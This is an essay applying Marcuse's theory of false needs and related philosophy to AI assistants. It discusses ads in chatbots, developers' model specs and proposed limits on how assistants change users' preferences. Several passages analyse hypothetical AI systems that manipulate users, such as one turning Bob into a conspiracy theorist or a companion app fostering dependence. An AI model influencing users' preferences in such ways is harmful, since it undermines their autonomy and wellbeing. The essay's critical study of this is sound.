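Microsoft put advertisements in its assistant Copilot before OpenAI put them in ChatGPT, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic has promised to keep them out of Claude. Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* reports that the promise excludes sponsored links, advertisers' influence on answers and unrequested product placements. Anthropic announced it alongside an expensive advertising campaign, timed for the Super Bowl, with the slogan "Ads are coming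 to AI. But not to Claude."

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* states that when someone asks Claude about running shoes or mortgages, its "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". This goes too far if it means that the company has no other interest in the answer. Refusing advertisements keeps the interests of shoe companies and banks out of the conversation, but Anthropic still wants subscribers to renew, and a flattering answer may encourage that more than a useful one.

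### Critical theorists on generative AI

Several recent writers have applied the thesis to AI and tend to find a close fit. In *AI and The Culture Industry* (2024), Konicz argued that AI suits the culture industry perfectly because it can only vary what already exists. People who made films and games brought their experience of work and society into them, and Konicz thought that machines would remove this source of subversion. He also predicted that AI would generate films and games for each customer from the data they leave behind, so that companies would compete to supply content people "don't even know they want". Hayner similarly holds that a language model can never go beyond what already exists, because it works from existing data.

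The premise that AI produces nothing new has not held up, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A defender of the premise could reply that a new proof is not a new kind of story, and that AI fiction is still formulaic. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence about the fiction. It does not follow from the fact that models learn from data, since human songwriters also learned from existing songs.

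Konicz and Hayner also depart from the theory they are applying. Adorno and Horkheimer blamed the uniformity of culture on technology's function in the economy, not on technology itself. They thought film and radio executives cited technical necessity to hide who was in charge. If models were uniform by nature, the executives would have been right, at least about AI. Jo and Raghavan call it premature to conclude that AI will narrow culture, and their results support Adorno and Horkheimer on this point. The same assistant led to more varied writing when the researchers paid for originality, so the uniformity depends partly on what people are paid for.

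Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, thinks the theory needs new concepts. Film and radio reproduced works that people had made, whereas AI systems generate works with no human original. Marxists used "false consciousness" to mean people's mistaken picture of their own place in society. Berry argues that AI leads beyond false consciousness to "post-consciousness", in which the boundary between a person's thinking and a machine's becomes porous.

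Berry's best example concerns music. Some people use software to generate endless background tracks, then use bots to play them on streaming services, which pay for each play. Berry cites an estimate that such artificial listening made up as much as a tenth of all streams in 2021. The circle Horkheimer and Adorno described at least needed real ticket sales, whereas these streams record demand without any audience. But this scheme cheats a payment system, and we can infer little from it about people such as Ana and Chen, who really are using their assistants.

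The idea of post-consciousness also seems premature. A model can influence someone's judgement without erasing the boundary between the person and the model. Researchers can still measure that influence by comparing people who used the model with people who did not, as the experiments on writing and vocabulary did.

### The fit, claim by claim

| Claim about the culture industry | How well it fits assistants | Main reason |
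|---|---|---|
| Its products are all alike | Partly | Models' answers cluster by default, and GPT-4's essays added fewer new ideas than people's did, but users can ask for variety and revise what they get |
| Its variety only sorts customers into types | Unknown for taste, poorly for practical matters | Advice often reflects a user's real circumstances, but an experiment would have to show whether it fits their taste or only their type |
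| It does the customer's thinking | Partly, depending on the user | Assistants supply drafts and criteria, but people with a reason to revise them usually do |
| Nobody can answer back | Poorly within a conversation, fairly well for decisions about the model | Users direct the conversation, while the company decides how much their feedback counts |
| Its products have merged with advertising | Poorly so far | ChatGPT's advertisements are separate from its answers by OpenAI's account, and Claude has none |
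| It creates the demand that it cites | Plausibly, without proof | There is evidence for each step, but no published test of the whole circle |

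## The objection that no one can say which needs are true

Even if an assistant has created some of the needs it meets, a critic who calls those needs false must give a standard for separating true needs from false ones. The grounding objection is that any such standard is arbitrary. On this view, "false need" just means a need the critic dislikes, and nobody could show that Ana has one, however much they learned about her evenings.

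Marcuse anticipated the objection in the chapter that introduces false needs, where he asked what tribunal could claim the authority to decide which needs are true. He proposed a standard, the "optimal development of the individual, of all individuals", given the best use of a society's resources. He thought people must settle the question for themselves, but "only in the last analysis", once they are free to give an answer of their own. Meanwhile, he wrote, "no tribunal can justly arrogate to itself the right to decide" for them.

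Several arguments support the objection, and an answer to one of them often leaves the others standing.

### Most needs come from other people

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had already tried to judge wants by their origin. *The Affluent Society* (Galbraith, 1958) questioned whether a rich country should keep raising its output just because people want more goods. Many economists refused to call the wants of well-supplied people less urgent, because nobody can reliably compare states of mind, even a man's hunger and his later envy of a neighbour's car. Galbraith thought this doubt offended common sense, but he accepted it for the sake of argument and looked at where wants come from, which seemed to avoid comparing feelings.

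Galbraith argued that production creates the wants it satisfies, so those wants cannot show that the production is urgent. He called this the dependence effect. He imagined a man whom demons fill every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. Galbraith thought it would be admirable to find him the goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, the man might ask whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. The dependence effect is close to retroactive need.

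Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people learn most of their wants from society and denied that anything followed about their importance. Hayek was an economist and a leading defender of free markets. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are born with hardly any wants except those for food, shelter and sex, and they learn the rest from others.
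2. The wants they learn include those for music, painting and literature.
3. These wants are important.
4. Therefore a want can come from other people and still be important.

Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools try to give children a taste for them. Hayek asked whether a pupil's love of poetry is worthless because a teacher instilled it.

Marcuse could accept all of this. He also believed that society shapes every need above the biological level, and he judged needs by what they do for people's development, which answers Hayek's argument. But he cannot define false needs by their origin in particular interests, because publishers are also a particular interest and profit from readers.

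Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought they could not, because rival producers pull each consumer in different directions and other people's example influences consumers more than any one producer does. These safeguards may be weaker for assistants. No neighbour takes part in Ana's conversations, and a friend she asks for a second opinion may have consulted the same model. But assistants compete with one another, and the experiments on biased writing assistants showed only that they shift people's opinions, not that they determine them.

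Hayek may have conceded more than he had to. If a teacher could completely determine her pupils' taste for poetry, people would worry about her power over them, but the poems would be no less worth reading. Even in this extreme case, the origin of a need doesn't settle its value. The dependence effect therefore weakens the supplier's excuse that it only gives people what they want, but it is a poor way to tell true needs from false ones.

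### Function depends on a view of the good life

Marcuse's other criterion was function, and it faces a different difficulty:

1. A need is false by its function if acting on it perpetuates toil, misery or injustice that people could avoid.
2. To say what people could avoid, a critic has to compare their society with a better one that it could become.
3. Calling the other society better requires a view of how people ought to live.
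4. People who disagree about false needs usually disagree about how people ought to live.

The political theorist Ross Fitzgerald (1985), in *Human Needs and Politics*, defends the third step. He argues that a claim about needs becomes factual only when someone specifies an end, such as a model of human health or excellence. Under one model, people need ambition, power and competition, while under another they need trust and cooperation. Even the need for food depends on an end, since someone on a religious fast can reply that health is not her aim. Fitzgerald also notices that a need for love sounds natural while a need to be sadistic sounds strange, which he takes as a sign that people use "real needs" to mean good ones.

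Marcuse hoped that his standard would make the comparison between societies a matter of fact. Bhikhu Parekh (1972), in *Utopianism and Manicheism*, reconstructs the procedure. The critic sets aside the existing institutions, adds up the society's material and intellectual resources, and works out how much freedom and happiness they could provide. Subtracting what people actually have gives a measure of surplus repression:

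surplus repression = attainable freedom and happiness − actual freedom and happiness

The standard is historical because what is attainable changes, but Marcuse still thought it was objective. Similarly, whether a death from tuberculosis was avoidable depends on when it happened, but not on anyone's opinion. No doctor could cure the disease in 1850, and antibiotics cure most cases today.

"The resources are calculable," Marcuse wrote, and a statistician can count homes, working hours and tonnes of steel. But the subtraction is in units of freedom and happiness, and there is no agreed rate for converting steel into either. Suppose a country could have either a six-hour working day with shared cars or an eight-hour day with a car for every household. Both options use the same resources, so counting them exactly wouldn't show which one develops people better. Marcuse could not settle it by asking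 people, because by his own account advertisers may have shaped their answers.

Another problem is that one of the criteria Parekh quotes from Marcuse leads to circular reasoning. By this criterion, one society is better than another if its institutions give people a better chance to develop their needs freely. To apply it, a critic must already have some idea of what freely developed needs are, yet the critic relies on the resulting judgement of the society to decide which needs are false.

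But some comparisons need no conversion rate. The bankers work until ten at night to pay for opera boxes that display their rank. If they all went home at seven and took cheaper seats, their ranking would stay the same and each would have three more hours to himself. A banker who loves his office might disagree, but recognising the waste doesn't require a judgement on capitalism. Similarly, if two versions of Ana's app comforted her equally well, but only one left her able to sleep on a night without it, that version would be better for her by almost any standard, because the other would make her dependent without comforting her any more.

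Marcuse's standard works best in cases like these. He tied its objectivity to meeting everyone's vital needs and reducing toil and poverty, aims that few people oppose when nothing else of value has to be given up. His standard therefore partly answers the argument about function. It does not support his claim that most of the prevailing needs to relax and have fun are false, because people would lose something they enjoy by giving up those needs, and somebody has to weigh that loss.

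### What free people would choose

Leaving the last word to free individuals looks like a way out, since the critic would no longer have to weigh anything for them. But it invites a charge of circularity:

1. True needs are those that people would affirm if they were free.
2. People are free only if they have no false needs.
3. Therefore nobody can tell whether people are free without already knowing which needs are false.

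A method can't help identify false needs if it requires removing them first. Marcuse encouraged this reading when he wrote that indoctrination reaches down to people's instincts. He also asked, without answering, how people whom society had dominated so effectively could create the conditions of freedom by themselves. Fitzgerald compares theories of this kind to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea of the general will, which is what people would want if they were true to their better natures. He argues that once a theory relies on what people would want, it no longer needs the support of actual people.

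The circle depends on the second premise, which a defender of Marcuse can replace. Freedom could mean conditions that an outsider can check, such as spare time, accurate information and contact with people who live differently. *Repressive Tolerance* (Marcuse, 1965), an essay about free speech, partly takes this approach. It requires that people have access to authentic information and think autonomously before their choices can count as democratic, though autonomous thought is much harder to check.

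With conditions like these, the test can produce a result, though Marcuse might not like it. Suppose the driver works six-hour days for a year, learns how the carmaker planned its advertising, and meets people who live happily without a car. If he still wants this year's model, Marcuse could accept the need as the driver's own or say that the driver isn't free yet. But if Marcuse would say the driver isn't free whatever the driver did, his argument is circular again.

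People can also be free in one respect and not in another. A smoker may see clearly that he does not need a new car. If manipulation affects only some of people's judgements, they can use the ones they have good reason to trust to examine the ones they doubt, which is how people usually discover that someone has misled them. This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, but a critic who believes that society has conditioned all of people's judgements cannot use it.

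### The critic's right to speak for others

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made the best-known attack on Marcuse in his short book *Herbert Marcuse* (1970). He asked how Marcuse had escaped the indoctrination that affected everybody else and, in a passage that Fitzgerald quotes, how he had "acquired the right to say of others what their true needs are".

The objection combines two arguments. The first is about knowledge. If society has shaped everyone's needs, it has shaped Marcuse's too, and without an explanation of how he escaped its influence, his verdict deserves no more trust than the electrician's. The second is about authority. Even someone who correctly identifies another person's needs may have no right to act on that knowledge against the person's will. Philosophers call such interference paternalism when its purpose is the person's own good.

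MacIntyre pressed both points in an essay for The New York Review of Books in October 1969. He read Marcuse as dividing people into a majority who cannot feel their true needs and a minority, Marcuse included, who must voice those needs for them. He saw a precedent in the Soviet Union, where a minority had claimed to re-educate the majority in order to liberate it. Without defending the existing order, MacIntyre objected that treating people as objects for others to liberate would make them passive, and he cited the young Marx's view that people must liberate themselves.

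The critics' main evidence is *Repressive Tolerance*, in which Marcuse argued that free discussion leads to truth only if people can think independently, and that media under monopoly control prevent this. He thought that tolerating all opinions equally then protects whoever is already in power. He concluded that where freedom and happiness are at stake, "certain things cannot be said" and certain policies cannot be proposed. The encyclopedia entry *Repressive Tolerance* explains that he wanted to withdraw freedom of speech and assembly from groups on the Right. Wayne Price, who criticizes Marcuse from the left in *Free Speech, Democracy, and Repressive Tolerance*, quotes Marcuse describing the proposal as "censorship, even precensorship".

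The essay is less sweeping than these lines suggest. Marcuse exempted academic debate, science and private religion, and he opposed all censorship of art and literature. He also said that no existing government would put his idea into practice. He pointed out that John Stuart Mill, a liberal defender of free speech, had limited liberty to people capable of improving through discussion. But Mill used that limit to justify despotism over peoples he called barbarians, so it is a poor precedent for anyone accused of elitism.

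Somebody would still have to decide which movements lost their rights. That is hard to reconcile with Marcuse's view a year earlier that any tribunal over people's needs was "reprehensible". Deciding what people may hear differs slightly from deciding which of their needs to satisfy, but in his theory the same conditioning produces both opinions and needs, so power over one brings much power over the other.

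Marcuse's statement that no tribunal may decide which needs are true does answer the charge of paternalism, but he did not hold to it consistently in *One-Dimensional Man*. He considered an "educational dictatorship", in which an enlightened few would force the rest to be free, and asked who would educate the educators. He called the only possible excuse for it weak and its risk terrible, but then suggested that existing societies might be running risks just as great. Fitzgerald concludes that Marcuse's utopia must involve such a dictatorship. The passage does not go that far, but it would do little to reassure a reader who feared one.

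It does not answer the argument about knowledge. Parekh points out that Marcuse sometimes called his society closed and able to contain every movement for change, and at other times said that it had only some totalitarian features and that large areas were still open. If the society had been completely closed, nobody could have written *One-Dimensional Man*. If it was partly open, Marcuse could have learned to see through it, but so could the electrician, and then the electrician's contentment counts for something again.

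Someone can make a claim about another person's needs without claiming authority over that person. Suppose Ana's sister tells her that she hardly goes out any more and shows her the calendar. The sister may be correct even if she has no authority to delete the app. Fitzgerald reports the philosopher Antony Flew's view that talk of people's supposed needs, as opposed to their actual wants, is often the mark of an authoritarian. That may be a fair warning about politicians, but it gives the sister no reason to keep quiet.

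### Contentment and protest as evidence

MacIntyre also criticized Marcuse in The New York Review of Books, writing that a rational person must make clear what evidence would count against their beliefs. Marcuse seems to leave no room for any. He says that when people embrace the needs society has given them, this "only testifies to the efficacy of the controls", and that the controls have affected even protest at its roots. In *Repressive Tolerance* he added that voting, writing to newspapers and demonstrating peacefully can strengthen the system, because they make it seem that people's liberties still work.

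Contentment and discontent cannot both support the same theory. Let H be the hypothesis that society has imposed people's needs on them, C the finding that they are content, and D the finding that they are not. Then:

P(H) = P(H | C) × P(C) + P(H | D) × P(D)

The probability of H before anyone looks is the average of its probabilities after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is, so contentment and discontent can't both raise it. If a critic starts at 50 per cent, expects to find contentment with a probability of 80 per cent, and would then raise the probability of H to 55 per cent, finding discontent must lower it to 30 per cent.

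Marcuse can avoid the contradiction by treating contentment as no evidence either way, and his word "only" may mean no more than that. He would then need other evidence, such as who profits from a need or what people want once their circumstances change. His theory implies, for instance, that people with shorter and more interesting work would need less passive entertainment. If a firm halved its staff's hours and made their work more varied, but they spent the extra time on the same television programmes, that would count against him.

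The rule applies equally to defenders of assistants. A company would be making the mistake that MacIntyre attributed to Marcuse if it took heavy use as proof of benefit and falling use as proof that its assistant had made people more independent.

### The same numbers with a different story

Hayek's poetry teacher and Galbraith's producers both create a want and then meet it, yet most people approve of the teacher. Carroll and colleagues found a formal counterpart to this when studying users whose preferences can change. They give an example about Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and a parallel example about a woman called Diana.

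Diana is lying on the sofa, tired, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She wants the trainer to leave her alone while she is tired, but once she is energetic, she wants the nudges and would want one the next time she is tired.

Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and the system's actions move her between her two states exactly as they move him between his. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, but many would be glad if it got Diana off the sofa. Any rule based only on the scores and the changes between states must give the same recommendation in both stories, so it is wrong in at least one of them if the right answers differ.

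No formula that uses only people's approval ratings from before and after an influence can always separate good influence from bad, even if the company knows every rating perfectly. So a company cannot solve the problem by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

The two cases may still differ in ways the scores leave out. Exercise is good for most people's health, conspiracy theories are usually false, and Diana may have installed the trainer because she knew how she tended to behave in the evenings. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, though they doubt that anyone could capture everything relevant in practice. They also note that their model gives people no direct way to score the change from one state to another. If it did, Diana might approve of becoming energetic while Bob objected to his conversion.

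The result also depends on readers' judgments, and the judgment about Diana is less certain than the one about Bob. Carroll and colleagues judged it undesirable to influence Bob but found it hard to say whether nudging Diana was acceptable, since she may have good reason to want some peace. Someone who opposes all unwanted influence could consistently apply a single rule and leave them both alone, but then the trainer would never help Diana.

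### No meaning or no neutral judge

The grounding objection can lead to two conclusions, which critics do not always separate. One is that the distinction between true and false needs is meaningless, so calling a need false can be neither correct nor mistaken. The other is that nobody can apply the distinction without relying on a view of the good life that other people reject.

None of these arguments shows that the distinction between true and false needs is meaningless. Hayek refutes one way of drawing it. The charge of circularity defeats one test, MacIntyre's questions concern who may apply the distinction, and the story of Diana shows that scores alone are not enough evidence. Fitzgerald's argument even implies that statements about needs can be true or false, as long as the speaker says what the thing is needed for.

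Hayek himself relied on something like the distinction between true and false needs when he separated how important a need feels from how important it is. He described people in Europe who went without enough food to dress respectably, and he was willing to call their effort misguided. He wrote that the importance they placed on appearing successful did not prove that the needs they sacrificed to it were unimportant.

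The arguments support the conclusion that no neutral judge exists, at least for the needs people argue about most. Turning Marcuse's resources into freedom and happiness requires a contested choice, and he never explained why his choice should count for more than the electrician's. The bankers' late nights are an easier case because nearly every view of the good life condemns them. Ana's case is harder because people will disagree about how much a quiet night is worth compared with a wider circle of friends.

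People can disagree about a standard without it being arbitrary. Two parents who disagree about how strict to be with their son may have no neutral person to settle it, but each can still give reasons, point to how he is doing and change their mind. A critic of Ana's app can likewise name a goal, such as Ana having people she can call when she is ill, and show how the app affects it. Ana may reply that she cares more about sleeping well, and the critic will have to take that seriously.

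Relying on Ana's five-star rating would not be neutral either, because somebody has to decide that what she approves of now counts for more than what she might say after a month without the app.

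## Reflective endorsement and basic needs as standards

Ana could decide for herself which of her attitudes towards the app should count by learning how her need for it arose and considering whether she still approves of it. Continued approval after this reflection is called reflective endorsement. By the basic needs standard, she needs the app only if she would come to serious harm without it, whatever her attitudes. Neither standard depends on Marcuse's theory of society, so a critic can use either without showing that an industry planned Ana's evenings or describing a better society in which she would spend them differently.

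### Wanting to want something

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt worked out a vocabulary for such attitudes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be free of, another desire. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he understands them better, but does not want to act on it by taking the drug. He called wanting a particular desire to govern what one does a second-order volition.

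Harry Frankfurt compared three addicts. One hates his craving and fights it, but always loses. Another is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third has no view about his craving and just wants the drug. A dealer who looked only at his sales could not tell the three apart. Similarly, a company that only counts messages cannot tell whether users welcome their desire to use its assistant, resist it or have no view about it.

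Frankfurt thought that people make a desire their own by identifying with it wholeheartedly, whatever caused it. On this view, the need to play is the great-grandchildren's own in the mill owner's band, which seems right. But the driver's need for this year's car would also be his own if the carmaker had somehow implanted both the desire and his approval of it.

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) identifies another weakness in Frankfurt's account. A second-order desire is still a desire, and being about another desire gives it no special authority. Ana may wish she didn't want to open the app only because a magazine article made her feel ashamed. Asking whether she approves of that wish raises the same question about a further desire. Frankfurt answered that people can commit themselves so decisively that further questions make no difference, but a thoroughly conditioned person could be just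 as decisive.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people unknowingly fit to what they can get. He distinguished these from deliberate self-training, as when someone who can't afford to travel works at enjoying her garden, and from learning, as when someone tries two jobs and finds out which suits her.

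Elster proposed, as a condition for autonomous preferences, that a change in the options available to a person should not by itself reverse how they rank any two things. If the person prefers x to y when the available options are S₁, they should not prefer y to x when the options change to S₂.

Ana might say she would rather talk to the app than to people, but then find she prefers the company of an old friend who moves into the flat downstairs. Her earlier preference may have been sour grapes, or she may have learned that she enjoys company more than she remembered. Elster distinguished the two by whether the old preference returns when the option disappears again, because people don't easily unlearn what they have learned. If the friend moves away and Ana goes back to saying she never cared for visitors, her earlier preference for the app was adaptive.

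People can become resigned without anyone else causing it, because it hurts less to stop wanting what they can't have. Elster therefore objected to theorists who notice that people's resignation suits the powerful and conclude that the powerful produced it. His objection is a serious problem for Marcuse, who was quick to infer that those who profit from a need imposed it. The makers of Ana's app may be profiting from a resignation that set in before she downloaded the app.

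An adaptive preference can also be a good one to have. For example, a runner who loses a leg may eventually stop longing to run marathons, and it would be cruel to wish for the longing to return.

### Learning where a desire came from

The American philosopher John Christman turned the history of a desire into a test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). By his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if the following conditions hold:

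1. The person did not resist the desire's development when paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. This lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality rules out relying on obvious contradictions, but it doesn't require good judgement or correct values. A stricter condition would have made the test depend on the critic's own values again.

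Christman's test gives people a way to judge a change in themselves, which Carroll and colleagues' model did not. It could therefore distinguish Bob, who would surely resist coming to crave conspiracy theories, from Diana, who might not mind coming to enjoy exercise.

The answer may depend on when people are asked. After his conversion, Bob might be grateful to the system for opening his eyes. The 1991 test avoids this problem because it concerns resistance to the desire as it develops. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asked instead whether people who reflected on a desire's history would feel alienated from it, meaning that they would disown it and feel it as a burden. That version works well for the brass band, whose members could find the mill owner's letters in an archive, be angry with him and go on playing. It works less well for Bob, because the system has shaped the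 judgment he would use to reflect.

Christman's second condition is meant to deal with such cases. It clearly excludes reflection under hypnosis or extreme exhaustion. But if a whole upbringing can count as inhibiting reflection, a critic can dismiss any endorsement, and the circularity in Marcuse's appeal to free people returns. Critics can avoid this only by naming the inhibiting factors in advance, in terms their opponents could check.

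Even unimpeded reflection can leave servile desires in place. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a Deferential Wife in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants to see and moves wherever his job takes him. She believes that serving him is her proper role, and she is happy. If she also knows that her mother raised her for this life, and is thankful for it, she seems to pass Christman's test. A defender of the test can say that if she failed, nuns and soldiers who have thought carefully about obedience would fail too. That is a good reason not to overrule her, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is good for her. The feuding families might likewise endorse their need for revenge after a full and honest discussion of where it came from.

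Habit can also produce something that looks like endorsement. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more because they chose it, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. If Ana began using the app half-heartedly and has now used it for a year, that year of use may be part of why she approves of it.

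The wording of a question also affects the answer. In a classic experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when researchers described its results as survival rates than when they described the same results as death rates. Ana might give one answer when asked whether she values her evening chats and another when asked whether she would like to be able to sleep without them.

### What people must have to avoid serious harm

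In *Claims of Need* (1985), the British philosopher David Wiggins argues that a person needs something in the most important sense if, given how things actually are, they cannot avoid serious harm without it. They can need it without wanting it or having heard of it. If the tax office is about to fine Chen, he needs to know about it even if he hasn't opened the letter.

Wiggins distinguished such needs by how bad the harm would be and how soon it would come. He also asked how entrenched a need is, meaning how hard it would be to change the circumstances that make the thing necessary, and whether the thing has a substitute. The woman in the pharmacy has a deeply entrenched need for sleep, but her need for a sleeping pill is less entrenched because moving to the day shift would work as well or better.

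Harm itself still requires a standard, and people with different views of the good life may disagree about what counts. Len Doyal, a philosopher, and Ian Gough, a political economist, tried to limit this disagreement in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). Their central argument can be put in four steps:

1. People have very different goals, but they have to act to pursue any of them.
2. People cannot act unless they are alive and in adequate physical health.
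3. They also cannot act unless they have enough autonomy to form aims and work out how to achieve them.
4. Therefore everyone needs physical health and autonomy, whatever else they value.

Fitzgerald argues that every claim about needs depends on an end. Doyal and Gough accept this point and answer much of it by choosing an end that nearly all other ends require. Even someone on a religious fast needs enough strength to pray. A martyr who seeks death is an exception, but one with little relevance to making chatbots.

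Doyal and Gough argue that autonomy depends on how well people understand themselves and their culture, on their mental health, and on their opportunities to do new and significant things. They also describe a more demanding form, critical autonomy, which is the ability to question the rules of one's own society and help change them. Marcuse thought false needs stunt a similar ability. From health and autonomy, Doyal and Gough derive a longer list of things that people in every culture need, including food, housing, health care, education and, importantly for Ana, significant close relationships.

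The argument is much better at showing that people need some health and autonomy than at showing how much they need, since people can pursue most goals with a bad knee. Doyal and Gough think that societies should aim for the best level they can achieve, but a reader could accept all four steps of the argument and still favor a lower standard.

It is also unclear whether a standard based on harm can condemn a need. It can rank needs, putting a homeless man's need for a room above a banker's need for an opera box. It can also show that a claim to need something is mistaken. A cheaper seat would do the banker no serious harm, so he doesn't need the box, however much he wants it. Marcuse, however, thought that people really have false needs and would be better off without them.

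An alcoholic's need is a harder case. If his body depends on alcohol, stopping suddenly could give him dangerous seizures. He therefore needs alcohol tonight in Wiggins's sense, although drinking is destroying his liver. Wiggins's distinctions allow a doctor to treat the need as urgent and still work to remove it. But to say that the need itself is objectionable, a critic has to add a principle. One candidate is that a need is objectionable if satisfying it damages somebody's health or autonomy and the person could live without the need.

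That principle would cover the alcoholic and the feuding families, but not most people's need to relax and have fun, and probably not even the driver's need for this year's car. Marcuse would have found it too weak. Its advantage is that someone who rejects his views on capitalism could still accept it.

### Two verdicts on Ana, Ben and Chen

Suppose Ana learns that the app's makers trained it on the ratings of lonely users, and her sister shows her how empty her calendar has become. If she is dismayed and wishes she could fall asleep without the app, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. If she thinks about it for a week and is still glad to have the app, she endorses her need for it, though habit may have contributed to her endorsement.

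The harm standard could lead to the opposite verdict in either case. Ana needs sleep, and if she can't sleep without the app, she currently needs the app too, although something else could probably replace it. She also needs close relationships. If she endorses the app while her last friendships lapse, the app is harming her and she has accepted that harm. If she is ashamed of using the app but sees as many people as ever, she may be rejecting a harmless habit.

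Marcuse's definition fits Ben poorly because Ben has lost a want. Frankfurt's terms suit him better. If Ben wishes he still cared about writing to his friends, he has a second-order desire without the matching first-order desire. If he has no such wish, his attitudes give no ground for complaint. Elster would ask what happened when the service went down for a month. If Ben came to prefer writing his own letters and switched back as soon as the service returned, his preference was following what was available. By the harm standard, Ben is fine as long as his friendships are, but that could change if he went to a funeral and had nothing to say.

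Chen's need for translation meets both standards. He would be unlikely to disown his wish to understand his landlord's letters, and without some way of reading them he could lose his home. If he learned that the tax office had stopped providing translations because newcomers have assistants, he would be angry with the tax office, not with his own need. The harm standard therefore avoids the absurd verdict that Marcuse's definition allowed, though it also implies that Chen needs a correct translation, not just one he is happy with.

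When the standards disagree about Ana, it helps to consider how the verdict will be used. Her sister should almost never delete the app from Ana's phone if Ana, on reflection, approves of it. But a company that claims to have improved Ana's life needs more than her approval, because that claim is also about her sleep and her friendships.

### Reflection in the developers' own documents

Companies that make assistants already use a version of reflective endorsement. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its model to think and behave. In the January 2026 version, whether it is all right for someone to rely on Claude depends heavily on whether they would endorse doing so on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can simply write it. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to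 give it while also caring whether they have other support in their lives.

The advice about emotional support goes beyond endorsement, because Claude would still have a reason to care whether Ana had other company even if she said, after long thought, that she wanted none. This is closer to Doyal and Gough's view that everyone needs close relationships. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, so the text is evidence of what the company intends, not of what Ana would get.

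In its equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it wanted to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the tool "according to their needs". Autonomy here mostly meant freedom to decide how to use the product. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, announced a new version organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". This is closer to what Doyal and Gough mean by autonomy, because a person can lose an ability while getting everything they ask for.

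*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), contains the passage closest to Christman's test. OpenAI wants its model to consider whether users would choose differently if they had the facts, saw effects they had missed or took more time to think. For example, someone might regret an angry email, or realise that a harder choice would serve their deeper commitments better. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but OpenAI forbids it to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

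That restriction is a sensible response to the worry about paternalism. An assistant has to guess what Ana would think after reflecting, and if it acted on the guess, it would be claiming the kind of authority over her needs that MacIntyre denied to Marcuse. The restriction also means the standard has little effect on users who don't want to reflect. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The angry email seems to be one of the easy ones, since most people have sent one and regretted it, so Ana's case would be a better test.

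Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also added defaults on supporting human agency. Defaults are instructions that users or developers can override. If Ben tells ChatGPT to stop suggesting that he write his own letters, it will presumably stop, whether he has thought it over or is just annoyed. A business that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models might override some defaults without asking Ana, although OpenAI's fixed principles prohibit using its models to undermine human autonomy.

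OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version of its Model Spec at 72 per cent for GPT-4o and 89 per cent for the later GPT-5 Thinking. These figures cover every kind of behaviour in the document, so they don't show how often a model helps people reflect.

Users' preferences also affect the standard itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the Model Spec has changed substantially since 2024 as the company has learned more about what users prefer. It is reasonable for OpenAI to listen to its users, but if assistants are changing what people prefer, a Model Spec that follows those preferences is a less independent check on the assistants.

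### Setting limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran would have developers go further and control how an assistant changes its users over time. They divide people's preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to their identity, and abstract values. Like Carroll and colleagues, they treat preferences as something the assistant's actions can change. They add the user's beliefs, and they separate what the assistant does from how its designers present it. The assistant should pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being, but only in ways that meet five constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

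- Inner coherence: it should not deepen conflicts within the user, for instance between what they want tonight and what they value.
- Reflective endorsement: the user should approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- Bounded influence: it should not move the user's preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not worsen the factual errors on which those preferences rest.
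- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what the user wants, the more it should keep their options open.

They write the endorsement constraint roughly as D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where τ is the history of the interaction and θ_T is the user's preferences at the end. D measures how dissatisfied the user, judging by those final preferences, is with the history compared with a readily available alternative, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Bob's history fully meets this constraint because he ends up a conspiracy theorist who is delighted with how he became one. Other constraints would have to protect him, on the grounds either that the theories are false or that his preferences have moved so far.

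To limit how far preferences move, Kanwal and Tran compare the user's expected preferences at each time t with what they would have been under a baseline policy. The distance between the two, Δ(t), must stay below a maximum at every step, and the sum of these distances must stay within a budget, B.

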